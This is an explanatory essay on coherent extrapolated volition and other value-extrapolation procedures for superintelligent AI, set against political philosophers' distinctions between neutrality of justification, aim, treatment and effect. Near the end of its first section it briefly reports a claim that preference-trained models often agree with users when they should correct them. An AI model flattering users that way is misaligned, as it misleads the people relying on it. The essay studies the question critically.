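# Neutrality of justification and neutrality of effect in value-extrapolation procedures

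## What is a value-extrapolation procedure, and why ask it to be neutral?

A value-extrapolation procedure gives an artificial intelligence (AI) its goal by having it work out what people would want under improved conditions, such as fuller knowledge or longer reflection. The AI then acts on the result instead of on values its designers wrote down. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He meant it for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

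The underlying idea predates the proposal. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, lists the most similar ideas in academic philosophy. One is reflective equilibrium, the method of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. Another is the ideal-advisor theory of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which ties what is good for a person to what a better-informed version of that person would want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, counts CEV as an early case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which designers specify a process for finding the goal rather than the goal itself.

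### Decision and volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, and the person he asks knows this. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B.

Giving Fred box A fulfills his request but does not help him, and Yudkowsky offers several explanations. Fred will be disappointed. He will predictably regret his choice. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known it was in box B, he would have chosen B. These explanations all apply to Fred, but in other cases only some of them could apply, since a person can be happy with a choice he would not have made with better information. CEV relies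 mostly on what Fred would have chosen if he had known more, with some weight on what he would regret.

The diamond case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who does not. In a harder case, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks him what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and views on moral questions he cannot yet pose. Different courses of learning would turn him into different people, who would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. Some of his present wishes are still relevant, though. He would not want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

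Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, to judge how reliable such an exercise is. *Spread* is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when a person would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and it ranges from wishes he would readily accept to ones he would find incomprehensible.

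Yudkowsky allows people to extrapolate each other's volition only over short distances, because they do it badly and have a strong tendency to interfere in other lives "for their own good". So if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision. Yudkowsky does not hold a superintelligence to the same limit, and much of the dispute about CEV concerns extrapolation beyond it.

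### The formula, clause by clause

CEV applies this treatment to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky states it in one sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains each clause.

Under the "knew more" clause, the procedure replaces Fred's false belief about the diamond with a true one and determines what he would then ask for. But the clause has a limit. If Fred refused even to consider that box A might be empty or to say what should happen if it were, and would still be indignant on opening an empty box, Yudkowsky would call his volition muddled on this point.

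"Thought faster" covers failures of reasoning. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, with another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky extends the clause to thinking better as well as faster, though this increases the distance between the actual person and the extrapolated one.

A third clause imagines people as more like "the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, but an inspection of Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition. Applying this clause takes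 more than correcting a mistake, because Fred's attitudes conflict and the procedure needs some way to determine which of them represent his volition. Yudkowsky relies on Fred's own view of the person he would like to be. Arbital concedes that giving a person more self-control raises the further question of which parts of the self ought to control the others.

The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI has to model people developing under one another's influence, rather than each person in isolation. This is partly for realism and partly so that the result includes the social forces "contributing to niceness". The AI may leave out other social forces. Yudkowsky gives the example of the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

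The next two clauses of the sentence deal with agreement. The extrapolation counts where it "converges rather than diverges". If humanity's course depends on decisions nobody has made yet, the AI should keep the options open. The extrapolation also counts where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Yudkowsky denies that this means a majority vote, since a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. The AI should consider only those desires that a person would want it to consider, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people turn out to want that.

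In a remark on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's idealised wishes that agree, not that all of those wishes will agree. His later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky expects a good deal of agreement, since some disputes rest on factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

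The later account replaces the poetic sentence with three conditions. People would know everything the AI knew; think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments; and know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. This list omits growing up together, which means the author changed the imagined improvements from one account to the next.

### Four design choices

The designer of such a procedure has to choose whose values it starts from, how it idealises them, how it combines them, and what its output may do. These choices are largely independent, and CEV is one set of answers among many.

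The people or other beings whose values the AI extrapolates form the *extrapolation base*. For CEV, this is every living human, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes. The Arbital page rejects several alternatives: only the people who contributed to the project, all mammals, all sapient life in the universe, and the human dead. A commenter on the page suggests others, such as weighting people by their present influence or including those who would have existed in future generations, and doubts that any option stands out clearly enough to settle the argument. Yudkowsky's main argument for using living humans is that this rule is simple and includes everyone who is now party to the political process.

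*Idealisation* means the hypothetical changes a procedure makes to people before working out what they would want. Designers have to decide which changes to make and how far to take them. Yudkowsky says he would accept a rule that extrapolated people just far enough for their wishes to agree, provided that versions of them extrapolated further kept a veto. A designer can also leave idealisation out. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did so in *Coherent aggregated volition* (2010), which proposes a rival scheme built from the volitions people actually have. The scheme seeks a combination of these volitions that is logically consistent and compact. Even without idealisation, then, a designer still has to combine the views of many people.

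The *aggregation rule* turns many wishes into one output. Yudkowsky's later account gives weight to the intensity of wishes and also draws on Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has limited influence and can use most of it on the decisions it cares about most. A small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals could then prevail over a largely indifferent majority. But bargaining needs a starting point, which is what happens if there is no deal, and a bad one can be disastrous. Thomas Cederborg found such a case, which Yudkowsky has since accepted. Suppose the fallback is a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator, that 1% of people would create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For a member of the other 99%, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly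 less than nothing. The majority would therefore do better to surrender the entire future to the 1%, in exchange for not being harmed, than to let the lottery run.

The remaining design choice is how much the output should control. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing something about. For example, if distant future versions of ourselves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp, that is a fairly good reason to stop people destroying cheesecake but a poor reason to fill present lives with it. He preferred a small set of background rules to managing individual lives, and in places he describes the aim as "emergency first aid". He also considered a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Another designer might let the output run everything,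 or limit it to advice.

### Why neutrality matters here

The demand for neutrality comes from how much the output might affect. People who dislike a law can campaign for its repeal or move to another country. A superintelligence with a single goal might set the conditions of life for everyone alive and everyone born later, so people whose way of life did badly under it would have nowhere else to go. Liberal political philosophers have long asked states not to take sides between conceptions of the good, or rival views of what makes a life worth living. It seems at least as reasonable to ask this of an authority that nobody can leave or vote out.

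It also comes from the designers' position. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He describes his aim as fairness and partly applies it. He would not write a bill of rights into the first version of the procedure, and he would not let the programmers define wisdom and then give the wise more weight, which he describes as taking over the world by proxy. He also admits that the programmers' choices will make huge differences whatever they intend, and that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision.

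An equal say in the input does not guarantee anyone an acceptable result. Yudkowsky grants that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest, and he calls this "a real possibility". A designer with impartial reasons could therefore still produce an outcome that favours some people, so the difference between neutral reasons and neutral results matters for assessing CEV.

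Critics charge that the procedure contains hidden Western liberal values. They argue that starting from individuals, giving each an equal share, and relying on what they would want after learning and arguing more already favors cultures that value those things over tradition, revelation or the authority of elders. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that attempts to give AI supposedly neutral ethical principles always import assumptions from particular moral traditions.

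### From 2004 to the present

Yudkowsky declared part of the essay obsolete in the essay itself. While writing, he had conflated a description of a good world to live in with an *initial dynamic*, his name for the first version of the procedure, which is meant to find out what people want to replace it with. Two days later he had separated the two. He now thought the graded rules about how much agreement each kind of action requires belonged to the good world, because in an initial dynamic they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. He kept the old text with a note saying so, and added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005. He kept the formula but withdrew these limits on its output, which would protect a dissenting minority from ambitious schemes. Critics and defenders who cite the limits are therefore citing a part of the proposal he had already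 withdrawn.

Yudkowsky kept the proposal but narrowed its role. His later account presents CEV as what one would ideally do with a superintelligence if one were extremely confident of being able to give it a complicated goal, and as unsuitable for the first advanced AI. That first system should be a "Task AGI", a general-purpose AI that carries out limited jobs, while CEV is something rival parties might agree on in advance for a second one. CEV poses practical difficulties because an AI running it would have an open-ended mission, its goal refers back to itself, and even terms such as "know more" or "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and "value-laden". The last difficulty also affects neutrality, because if nobody can specify what it is to know more without making a value judgment, the designers' values can influence the procedure from the first clause of its definition. In a note added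 in 2023 to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of present intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

CEV remains a standard term in the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, lists it with AI alignment among four key safety terms. Writers on the Alignment Forum were still publishing new posts under the heading around the start of 2025, including one by Cederborg about a flaw he finds in many proposed goals for AI. An editor revised GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page in April 2026. This is evidence that people still discuss the idea, but it gives little indication of how many accept it.

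Recent research papers mostly mention CEV to depart from it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds the framing not very useful, arguing that people have the particular morality of their own culture, not a hidden common goal. Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and writing in their own names, trace CEV to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents would come to agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions. They consider this assumption optional and doubtful, and want AI developers to manage lasting disagreement through local norms and institutions. Their description of CEV is only partly right. The procedure does not act where wishes fail to agree, and Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory. Their other objection does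 not depend on convergence, since CEV does give idealised wishes authority over the ones people now express.

*Positive Alignment* treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing leads to any coherent endpoint. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often ruin societies. They want AI to meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness whatever people prefer. Yet they defend that standard as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with, which is close to Yudkowsky's own argument. The dominant practical method of alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on the preferences that human raters express and extrapolates nothing. Kazeev and Phan say it often rewards a model for agreeing with its users when it should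 correct them, much as a helper might hand Fred box A.

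## What can it mean for a rule or policy to be neutral?

Political philosophers distinguished neutral reasons from neutral results when thinking about states. Citizens disagree about religion, work, art and family, and almost any law will suit some of them better than others. Liberals who ask the state to be neutral mean different things by neutrality. Gerald Gaus complained in *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle* (2003) that most political philosophers seemed to know whether they supported neutrality, although there was considerable confusion about what it was.

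### Four kinds of neutrality

Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), sorts the possible meanings with a simple scheme. With intentions *I*, a state adopts a policy *P*, which it can expect to have effects *E*. Intentions can mean either the result that policy-makers want or their basic reason for acting, so the scheme has room for four kinds of neutrality:

- *Neutrality of aim* concerns *I*, understood as the state of affairs the policy-makers want to bring about. A state violates it by adopting a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful.
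- *Neutrality of justification* also concerns *I*, understood as the fundamental reason for the policy. A state violates it when that reason involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good.
- *Neutrality of effect* concerns *E*. A state violates it when a policy leaves one conception of the good more or less successful than its rivals, compared with some stated baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the difference.
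- *Neutrality of treatment* concerns *P* itself. A state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others, whatever success they then have.

A law that closes all shops on Sundays may aim only to give families and friends a day off together, and its justification may be that rest is good for people's health. If so, it satisfies neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification. But the law fits the Christian calendar, and a Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturdays loses a second day's trade. This violates neutrality of treatment. It also violates neutrality of effect if the loss makes it harder to live as an observant Jew and the state does not make up for it elsewhere.

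Aim and justification usually go together, since people who value a way of life tend to want more of it, but a policy can be neutral in one and not the other. A government has a non-neutral aim but a neutral justification if it tries to spread a religion only because it expects a shared faith to reduce crime. Conversely, a council that wants only to save money might refuse to repair the road to a monastery because it thinks monks waste their lives.

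Philosophers also disagree about how to identify a policy's justification or aim. Collis Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, distinguishes two versions of neutrality of justification. The first concerns the reasons officials actually give in public. The second requires only that a good neutral reason exists, even if nobody has offered it, so a legislator with sectarian motives can satisfy it by luck. On aims, George Sher asks how the legitimacy of an old law could depend on the thoughts of people long dead. Matthew Kramer, who defends neutrality of aim, answers that we identify a law's aim by interpreting its wording, what officials said about it and the circumstances, and asking which objective best explains why the state adopted and kept the law.

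### How the distinction developed

Much of this vocabulary dates from the 1980s. Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a state with neutral reasons can still have non-neutral policies. Charles Larmore defended neutrality in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987) as a feature of how a state justifies its decisions, not of their outcomes. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), Will Kymlicka replied to critics who held that the liberal state is biased towards individualistic ways of life. He distinguished "justificatory" from "consequential" neutrality. A liberal can then concede that individualists may do better where the law protects individual choice and still claim that the reasons for protecting it are neutral. In *Neutrality and Utility* (1990), Richard Arneson separated a policy's aim from what he called its procedure, which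 is roughly what Patten means by justification.

John Rawls disliked the word "neutrality" and distinguished its meanings before using it in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In one sense, a procedure is neutral if one can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency. Rawls said his theory of justice was not neutral in this sense, because its principles have moral content. He thought it could be neutral in aim, which means that the state should do nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", his term for a religious, philosophical or moral view that covers much of life. The state should also secure an equal opportunity to pursue any way of life that respects the principles of justice. But he abandoned "neutrality of effect or influence" as impracticable. Any constitution will affect which doctrines gain and keep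 followers, he argued, and it is futile to try to cancel these effects or even to find out how deep they go.

### Patten's dilemma

Patten argues that both older approaches, neutral intentions and neutral effects, give the wrong answers in clear cases. Suppose legislators make the majority religion the official one, but have no view on whether it is true or valuable. They expect that associating the state with it will make the state seem more legitimate to many citizens, and therefore more effective at everything else it does. The policy counts as neutral in both aim and justification, because the legislators aim at a more effective state and their reason is that this would have good consequences. But the state now officially prefers one religion, which most people would call a plain breach of neutrality.

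Kramer imagines a state, Convivia, that establishes Buddhism as its national religion for the sake of social stability. He denies that this policy is neutral in aim, because a neutral state needs neutral means as well as neutral ends, and Convivia has intentionally raised one religion above the others as a means. Tahzib replies that a person who intends an action need not intend everything that follows from it. Suppose a state makes schoolchildren recite prayers to keep the peace, and this works but also puts a generation off religion. The legislators would still have achieved everything they intended. Even if prescribing prayer just is favouring religion, they need not have intended to favour religion, just as someone who intends to thank three people need not intend to thank a prime number of people.

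Tahzib's reply works better for the school prayers than for Convivia. As he describes the case, the government expects the spread of Buddhism to bring peace and public spirit. The plan would fail if Buddhism didn't spread, so the government intends Buddhism to gain, even if only as a means. That policy therefore violates neutrality of aim but satisfies neutrality of justification. Patten's case is different because a state can use a religion's prestige without converting anyone. All state churches set up for public order can have a neutral justification, though not all are neutral in aim.

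Many Western governments have promoted an official language, set a core curriculum, chosen national holidays and renamed streets after national heroes. Tahzib notes that they often did so for the sake of civic peace and social cohesion, which are neutral reasons, but that these policies still promote one national culture.

The other half of the dilemma concerns effects. Assessing them requires some measure of a way of life's success, and Patten adapts two from Raz: *popularity*, which is how many people hold a conception of the good, and *realisability*, which is how easily they can live by it. A state that legalises the rites of a small sect may make its way of life much easier to follow without increasing its membership. A fashion for surfing could double the number of people who want to surf but crowd the beaches until few of them can.

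By these measures nearly every policy has unequal effects, including the policies liberals care about most. Dull or unpopular ways of life lose members when people are free to leave them. A fair distribution of resources makes life relatively harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not think the state owes anyone compensation for this. Patten takes this argument from Kymlicka and Arneson. Rawls held only that no state could achieve neutrality of effect, but the example of the basic liberties suggests that liberals would not want it even if they could have it. Patten concludes that a requirement of neutral intentions would permit too many policies, while a requirement of neutral effects would rule out almost all of them.

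Andrew Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, disputes objections to both neutrality of justification and neutrality of effect. He argues that if some neutrally justified policies seem non-neutral, this suggests that neutral justification is not enough, but it may still be necessary. A state can restrict itself to public reasons, count the equal treatment of religions among them, and sometimes find that the balance favours a policy with unequal impact. On effects, he points out that a policy's effect is the difference it makes compared with some alternative, so a policy has as many effects as it has alternatives. A law against assault benefits the weak more than the strong compared with having no law, but nobody calls it biased for that reason. Likewise, basic liberties count as non-neutral only in comparison with locking people into their existing ways of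 life, and Lister sees no reason to accept that baseline.

Lister's answer on effects requires a better baseline, which is difficult to find. Tahzib considers a Britain that is 60% Christian, 25% atheist and 5% Muslim. If the baseline is an equal number of followers for each outlook, the state should apparently try to even out these figures. If it is the existing distribution, the state has to preserve whatever past favouritism produced. A baseline of fair opportunity avoids both results, but then the theory of fairness seems to determine what the state should do, and the idea of neutrality becomes redundant.

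Patten (2015) replies to each of Lister's points in *Equal Recognition: A Reply to Four Critics*. He accepts that philosophers may call a state church neutral if public reasons support it, but says they will then need another word for the difference between states that favour some religions and states that try not to. He does not strongly object to the point about baselines. If someone chose a baseline that made neutrality of effect agree with neutrality of treatment, he would regard the remaining disagreement as one about names. Given this concession, his dilemma defeats versions of neutrality of effect that count the gains and losses from people's own free choices as effects of the policy, but not every possible version.

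### Equal treatment and unequal results

Neutrality of treatment needs a way to compare policies without looking at their effects, or it would be the same as neutrality of effect. Patten illustrates this with a philanthropist who has money for two worthy projects. She could divide it to make their success as equal as possible, or she could give each the same amount. The first rule equalises outputs and the second equalises inputs, and they usually require different divisions. Patten proposes that states should equalise inputs. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25% treats them unequally, even if the legislators had no view of either way of life and the tax changes nobody's allegiance.

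Patten's other example shows equal treatment with unequal results. A local authority that has always prohibited team sports on a field it owns now lets any group sign up to play the team sport of its choice. Many residents want to play softball, but only a handful want to play cricket. Softball becomes much more realisable because its players now have somewhere to play. The cricketers have the same right to use the field, but there are too few of them for a proper game. Neutrality of effect therefore fails, even when success is measured by realisability. In Patten's view, the authority has still not taken sides, because it has given both groups the same permission, and this would be true however many players turned up.

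Patten's verdict is less convincing if the authority is the reason cricket is rare. Suppose it had paid for softball coaching in local schools for thirty years and never for cricket. Opening the field to everyone would then treat everyone equally but leave the results of earlier unequal treatment in place. Patten's defence of the example assumes that citizens already have their fair share of resources and accommodation, so a state would have to meet that condition before it could tell the cricketers they had no complaint.

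Patten also considers the opposing view, that fairness requires the state to promote the equal success of different ways of life. Its supporters can argue that a bystander who does nothing while a bully beats up a weakling is not really neutral. Patten replies that this view has strange consequences, since the authority would have to bring cricket up to the level of softball or drag softball down, and that it conflicts with the idea that people who have their fair share are responsible for the aims they choose. But he does not claim to have settled the matter. He says neutrality of treatment "stands or falls" with the theory that justice concerns people's shares of resources and not how well their lives go as a result. Anyone who thinks justice depends partly on how well lives go will have to give some weight to equal success.

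Lister raises a more basic doubt about what equal treatment is. Suppose the philanthropist's two projects are school associations, one in a rich neighbourhood that can easily raise money and one in a poor neighbourhood that cannot. Giving both the same amount would treat them identically but might not show equal concern for the children, so we need a theory of justice to decide which equalities matter. Patten accepts this for the treatment of persons, but says that his principle concerns the treatment of conceptions of the good and already assumes a background theory of what each person should have. Applying neutrality of treatment therefore requires a good deal of prior moral argument, even though the philanthropist example makes it look like simple arithmetic.

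Official symbols cause a different problem. Italian courtrooms display crucifixes, and a taxpayer-funded chaplain opens each session of the United States Senate with a prayer. Neither stops anyone from living by another religion or by none. Tahzib argues that Patten's later view, which uses people's fair opportunities as the baseline, therefore cannot detect what is non-neutral about these symbols. Patten has since answered that fairness also covers access to the state's symbolic resources. Tahzib thinks this makes neutrality too demanding, because if a publicly funded Christmas tree reduces a non-Christian's opportunities, then an advertisement for National Health Service jobs reduces the opportunities of people who want other careers. The comparison is weak. The health service advertises to fill vacancies, and few people would take this as a sign that only nurses fully belong to the nation.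 People could more easily take a prayer at the opening of the legislature as a sign that only believers fully belong.

### Defenders of neutral effects, and neutrality as a matter of degree

Neutrality of effect has few defenders. Tahzib lists Robert Goodin and Andrew Reeve, Burleigh Wilkins, and Steve Clarke. Clarke's version is less demanding than the one Rawls rejected. It requires that the state's actions not give some people greater opportunities than others to pursue their ideals, so it does not require equal numbers of followers or equal success.

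Tahzib thinks philosophers have been too quick to discard neutrality of effect, though he is not a strict defender of it. He argues that if we ignore effects entirely, we cannot criticise the neutrality of a state whose laws together bring its whole public culture into line with one worldview. For example, rules that keep religion out of political argument can have neutral reasons and still, over time, produce a secular culture in which religious citizens feel like strangers. He proposes that neutrality has three dimensions (justification, intention and effect) and that a state is neutral to the extent that it does well on all of them.

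Tahzib first considers an all-or-nothing version, under which a neutral state must have neutral justifications and intentions and must not make it exceedingly difficult for anyone to live by a reasonable conception of the good. But in a large society, almost any law will make life exceedingly difficult for someone with eccentric aims. A weaker test, which only forbids making a way of life virtually impossible, would let the state heavily disadvantage some people and still pass. Tahzib therefore drops thresholds and places states on a scale, with actual states falling between two extremes. At one end is a state whose reasons, intentions and effects favour no one. At the other is a state that justifies its laws by scripture, intends to promote Christianity, greatly advantages Christians and grievously disadvantages everyone else.

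This explains why people disagree about Convivia. They are judging different dimensions, and a state can be neutral in its justification but not in its effects. It also lets us compare a slightly partisan state with a thoroughly partisan one, which a simple yes or no would not. But it gives no overall verdict when the dimensions conflict, as they do in most disputed cases. Tahzib admits that he has no general rule for weighing the dimensions, and suggests that how to weigh them may depend on why neutrality matters.

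### Neutral grounds for neutral rules

Philosophers disagree about whether the justification for neutrality must itself be neutral. In *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Gaus explains Larmore's position by distinguishing two levels of neutrality. At the first level, the principles that determine when the law may interfere with people are neutral between conceptions of the good. At the second, the justification of those principles is also neutral. On Larmore's reading, John Stuart Mill reached only the first level. Mill's principles leave people free to live in many different ways, but he defended them by appealing to individuality, the ideal of a life that a person shapes for himself. Someone who values obedience to tradition could reasonably reject that ideal, and Mill's argument would then give him no reason to accept the principles. Larmore and Rawls want a "neutral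 justification of neutrality", one that reasonable people could accept whatever their view of the good life.

Patten uses the image of a river to draw a similar contrast. An upstream principle of neutrality constrains every other justification, so nothing non-neutral may come before it. It is therefore open to the objection that its supposedly neutral starting point favours someone. Thomas Nagel raised this objection in 1973 against Rawls's original position, an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their own place in society or their own conception of the good. Nagel argued that the original position presupposes a liberal and individualistic view, in which the best one can wish for is to follow one's own path unimpeded.

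Downstream neutrality follows from a deeper value that is not itself presented as neutral. In Patten's example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden, which is also neutral. The United States is still neutral in the dispute, even though its reason for being neutral is not impartial. Similarly, a state might protect all speech regardless of content because it believes, as Mill did, that free discussion reveals the truth.

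The deeper value in Patten's theory is a fair opportunity for *self-determination*, by which he means being able to pursue and fulfil the conception of the good one actually holds. Suppose a local authority builds an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxation and does nothing comparable for other pursuits. Residents who do not care for lacrosse have lost money they could have spent on their own aims, and being free to take up lacrosse does not help them with the aims they have now. Patten concludes that the authority has denied them a fair opportunity, even though it never judged lacrosse to be better than anything else.

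Because neutrality rests on the value of fair opportunity for self-determination, it has limits. A person whose way of life denies self-determination to others cannot claim neutral treatment for it, since he would be demanding an opportunity that he wants the state to withhold from them. Other values can also outweigh the state's reason to be neutral. Patten can accept what Nagel said about Rawls without damaging his own view, because he claims only that fair opportunity for self-determination is a sound value from which neutral treatment follows, not that the value is itself neutral.

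Lister objects that neutrality of treatment may still need neutral justification. Treatment is equal or unequal only relative to a baseline of just institutions, and people with different conceptions of the good will describe those institutions differently. Someone who believes the state should help people live well could accept equal treatment but replace fair opportunity for self-determination with fair opportunity to flourish. If she thinks meaningful work contributes far more to a good life than wealth does, she would judge an economy partly by how it distributes the chances of meaningful work. Once everyone had a fair chance, she would treat all ways of life alike, neither pressuring nor compensating people who preferred to get rich.

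In his 2014 book, also called *Equal Recognition*, Patten argued that a baseline of this kind would undermine self-determination. Lister thinks this argument works only against a crude opponent who would decide everyone's rights by what produces the most flourishing. The woman in Lister's example respects people's rights and uses her view of the good life only to decide what those rights entitle them to.

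Lister is right that neutrality of treatment does not by itself rule out ranking ways of life. In his example, the state sets a baseline that favours people who care about their work over people who care about money before it considers any particular policy, and every later act of equal treatment preserves that advantage. Patten could exclude this by requiring neutral reasons for the baseline, but that would reintroduce neutrality of justification. He could also argue directly that people's interest in fulfilling the aims they have takes priority over their interest in having better ones. That argument would appeal to a contested value, but a downstream theory can do that, and Lister does not show that the argument must fail. Lister also describes a middle course, in which Patten would hold that the principle of fair opportunity for self-determination is simply true and require neutral justification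 only among people who accept it. Patten can therefore do without neutral foundations, but he still has to defend his baseline against people who would build a different view of the good life into it.

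## Can the design be justified without ranking ways of life?

Neutrality of justification is easier to check for CEV than for most laws, because Yudkowsky wrote down why he chose it.

However, people who ask for a neutral justification may want a reason that ranks no way of life above another, as Patten's definition requires, or a reason that people could accept whatever their way of life, which is closer to what Larmore and Rawls had in mind. Suppose two congregations both want the town hall on Sunday mornings, and the council draws lots because it has no business choosing between them. This reason ranks neither congregation above the other. But a congregation that believes God has promised it the hall cannot accept the reason, because it believes the matter was already settled.

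### Yudkowsky's stated motivations

One of the seven motivations Yudkowsky lists in the 2004 essay is to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind". He reasons that whoever happens to program the first superintelligence has no more right than anyone else to settle the future. This applies to a devout programmer as much as to an atheist. On Arbital he makes the same point in terms of not being "a jerk". A designer who gives everyone a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are neat is imposing his taste on people who don't want one, even though he isn't being selfish.

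Another motivation is to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting point. A war over a superintelligence would endanger almost every way of life, so people can want to prevent it without deciding which way of life is best. A few people might still be unmoved. For example, Yudkowsky supposes that the ancient Greeks, his usual example of people with an alien morality, would have told an AI to promote glorious death in battle.

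Yudkowsky also wants to spare humanity from wishing forever that the programmers had done something differently. He complains that other people propose "Four Great Moral Principles" for an AI without asking what happens if the principles are wrong. To show the danger, he treats human motivation as a sum of hundreds of terms, *U*(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + …, although he does not think minds work this way. If a designer copies only the first ten terms into a machine, the copies will be slightly inaccurate and *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅ will be missing. The AI will give up anything in the missing terms for a small gain in the ten it has, for example by keeping people safe at the expense of their liberty. This argument counts against a Christian list of principles as much as a utilitarian one.

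The aim of helping people is also neutral, as long as help is left undefined. The aim of keeping humankind in charge of its own destiny is harder to call neutral. Yudkowsky considers it an advantage of CEV that humanity never hands its future to "an external god, even a humane external god". He means a machine with its own values, so he need not be disparaging religion. But he does prefer collective self-rule to good rule from outside, and some people care more about being ruled well than about ruling themselves.

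The motivation "Encapsulate moral growth" involves a more obvious judgment. Yudkowsky writes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. He recalls how recently black Americans rode in the back of the bus and asks which present customs will horrify later generations. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools.

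A defender could say that the bus example is a judgment about justice, which liberals who believe in neutrality have always allowed themselves. Segregation wronged people, and one can say so without any view of what makes a life worth living. But over the same few thousand years, people have also changed their minds about honour, chastity, obedience to parents and the worship of gods. Anyone who calls the overall change an improvement has taken a position on these as well, and a traditionalist may think that moral ideas have decayed.

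On Arbital, Yudkowsky replaces this judgment with a weaker one. He says that if we call a move towards liberal democratic values "progress", we presume that we already know the answer. He looks instead for an abstract description of valid moral change, and suggests change that comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. This means he no longer has to say that the present is better than the past, but he still needs a view of which causes of moral change are valid. He leaves out prayer, obedience and initiation, which some traditions regard as ways of coming to see what is good.

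The remaining motivation includes defending "humane nature", by which Yudkowsky means what people, being human, wish they were. He describes it by listing things he values, including love, laughter, fairness, compassion, sexuality, self-reliance, moral argument, naughtiness and "juvenile mischief". Piety, honour, obedience and reverence for the dead are not on the list. The list is open-ended, and he admits he is not sure that extrapolation would find these traits. Still, these are qualities he admires, and they would suit some ways of life much better than others.

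Whether these two motivations make the justification non-neutral depends on which reasons count. If the designer's own reasons count, the justification for CEV is partly non-neutral. If it is enough that a good neutral reason exists, as in the weaker version of neutrality of justification that Tahzib describes, most parts of the design still have support without the appeals to moral growth and humane nature. The worry about hijacking by itself supports including everyone, giving them equal shares and refusing to write a bill of rights. But the filter on social influences loses some of its support, because realism is a reason to model how people affect one another, not to leave out trash-talk television. Yudkowsky would have to rely on the extrapolated people to exclude it themselves, as his wording suggests they might.

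Yudkowsky's fallback plans are harder to justify neutrally. If most of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, he would consider starting instead from an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism or "transpersonal philosophy", or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. To choose between these, a designer would have to decide which kind of person is better.

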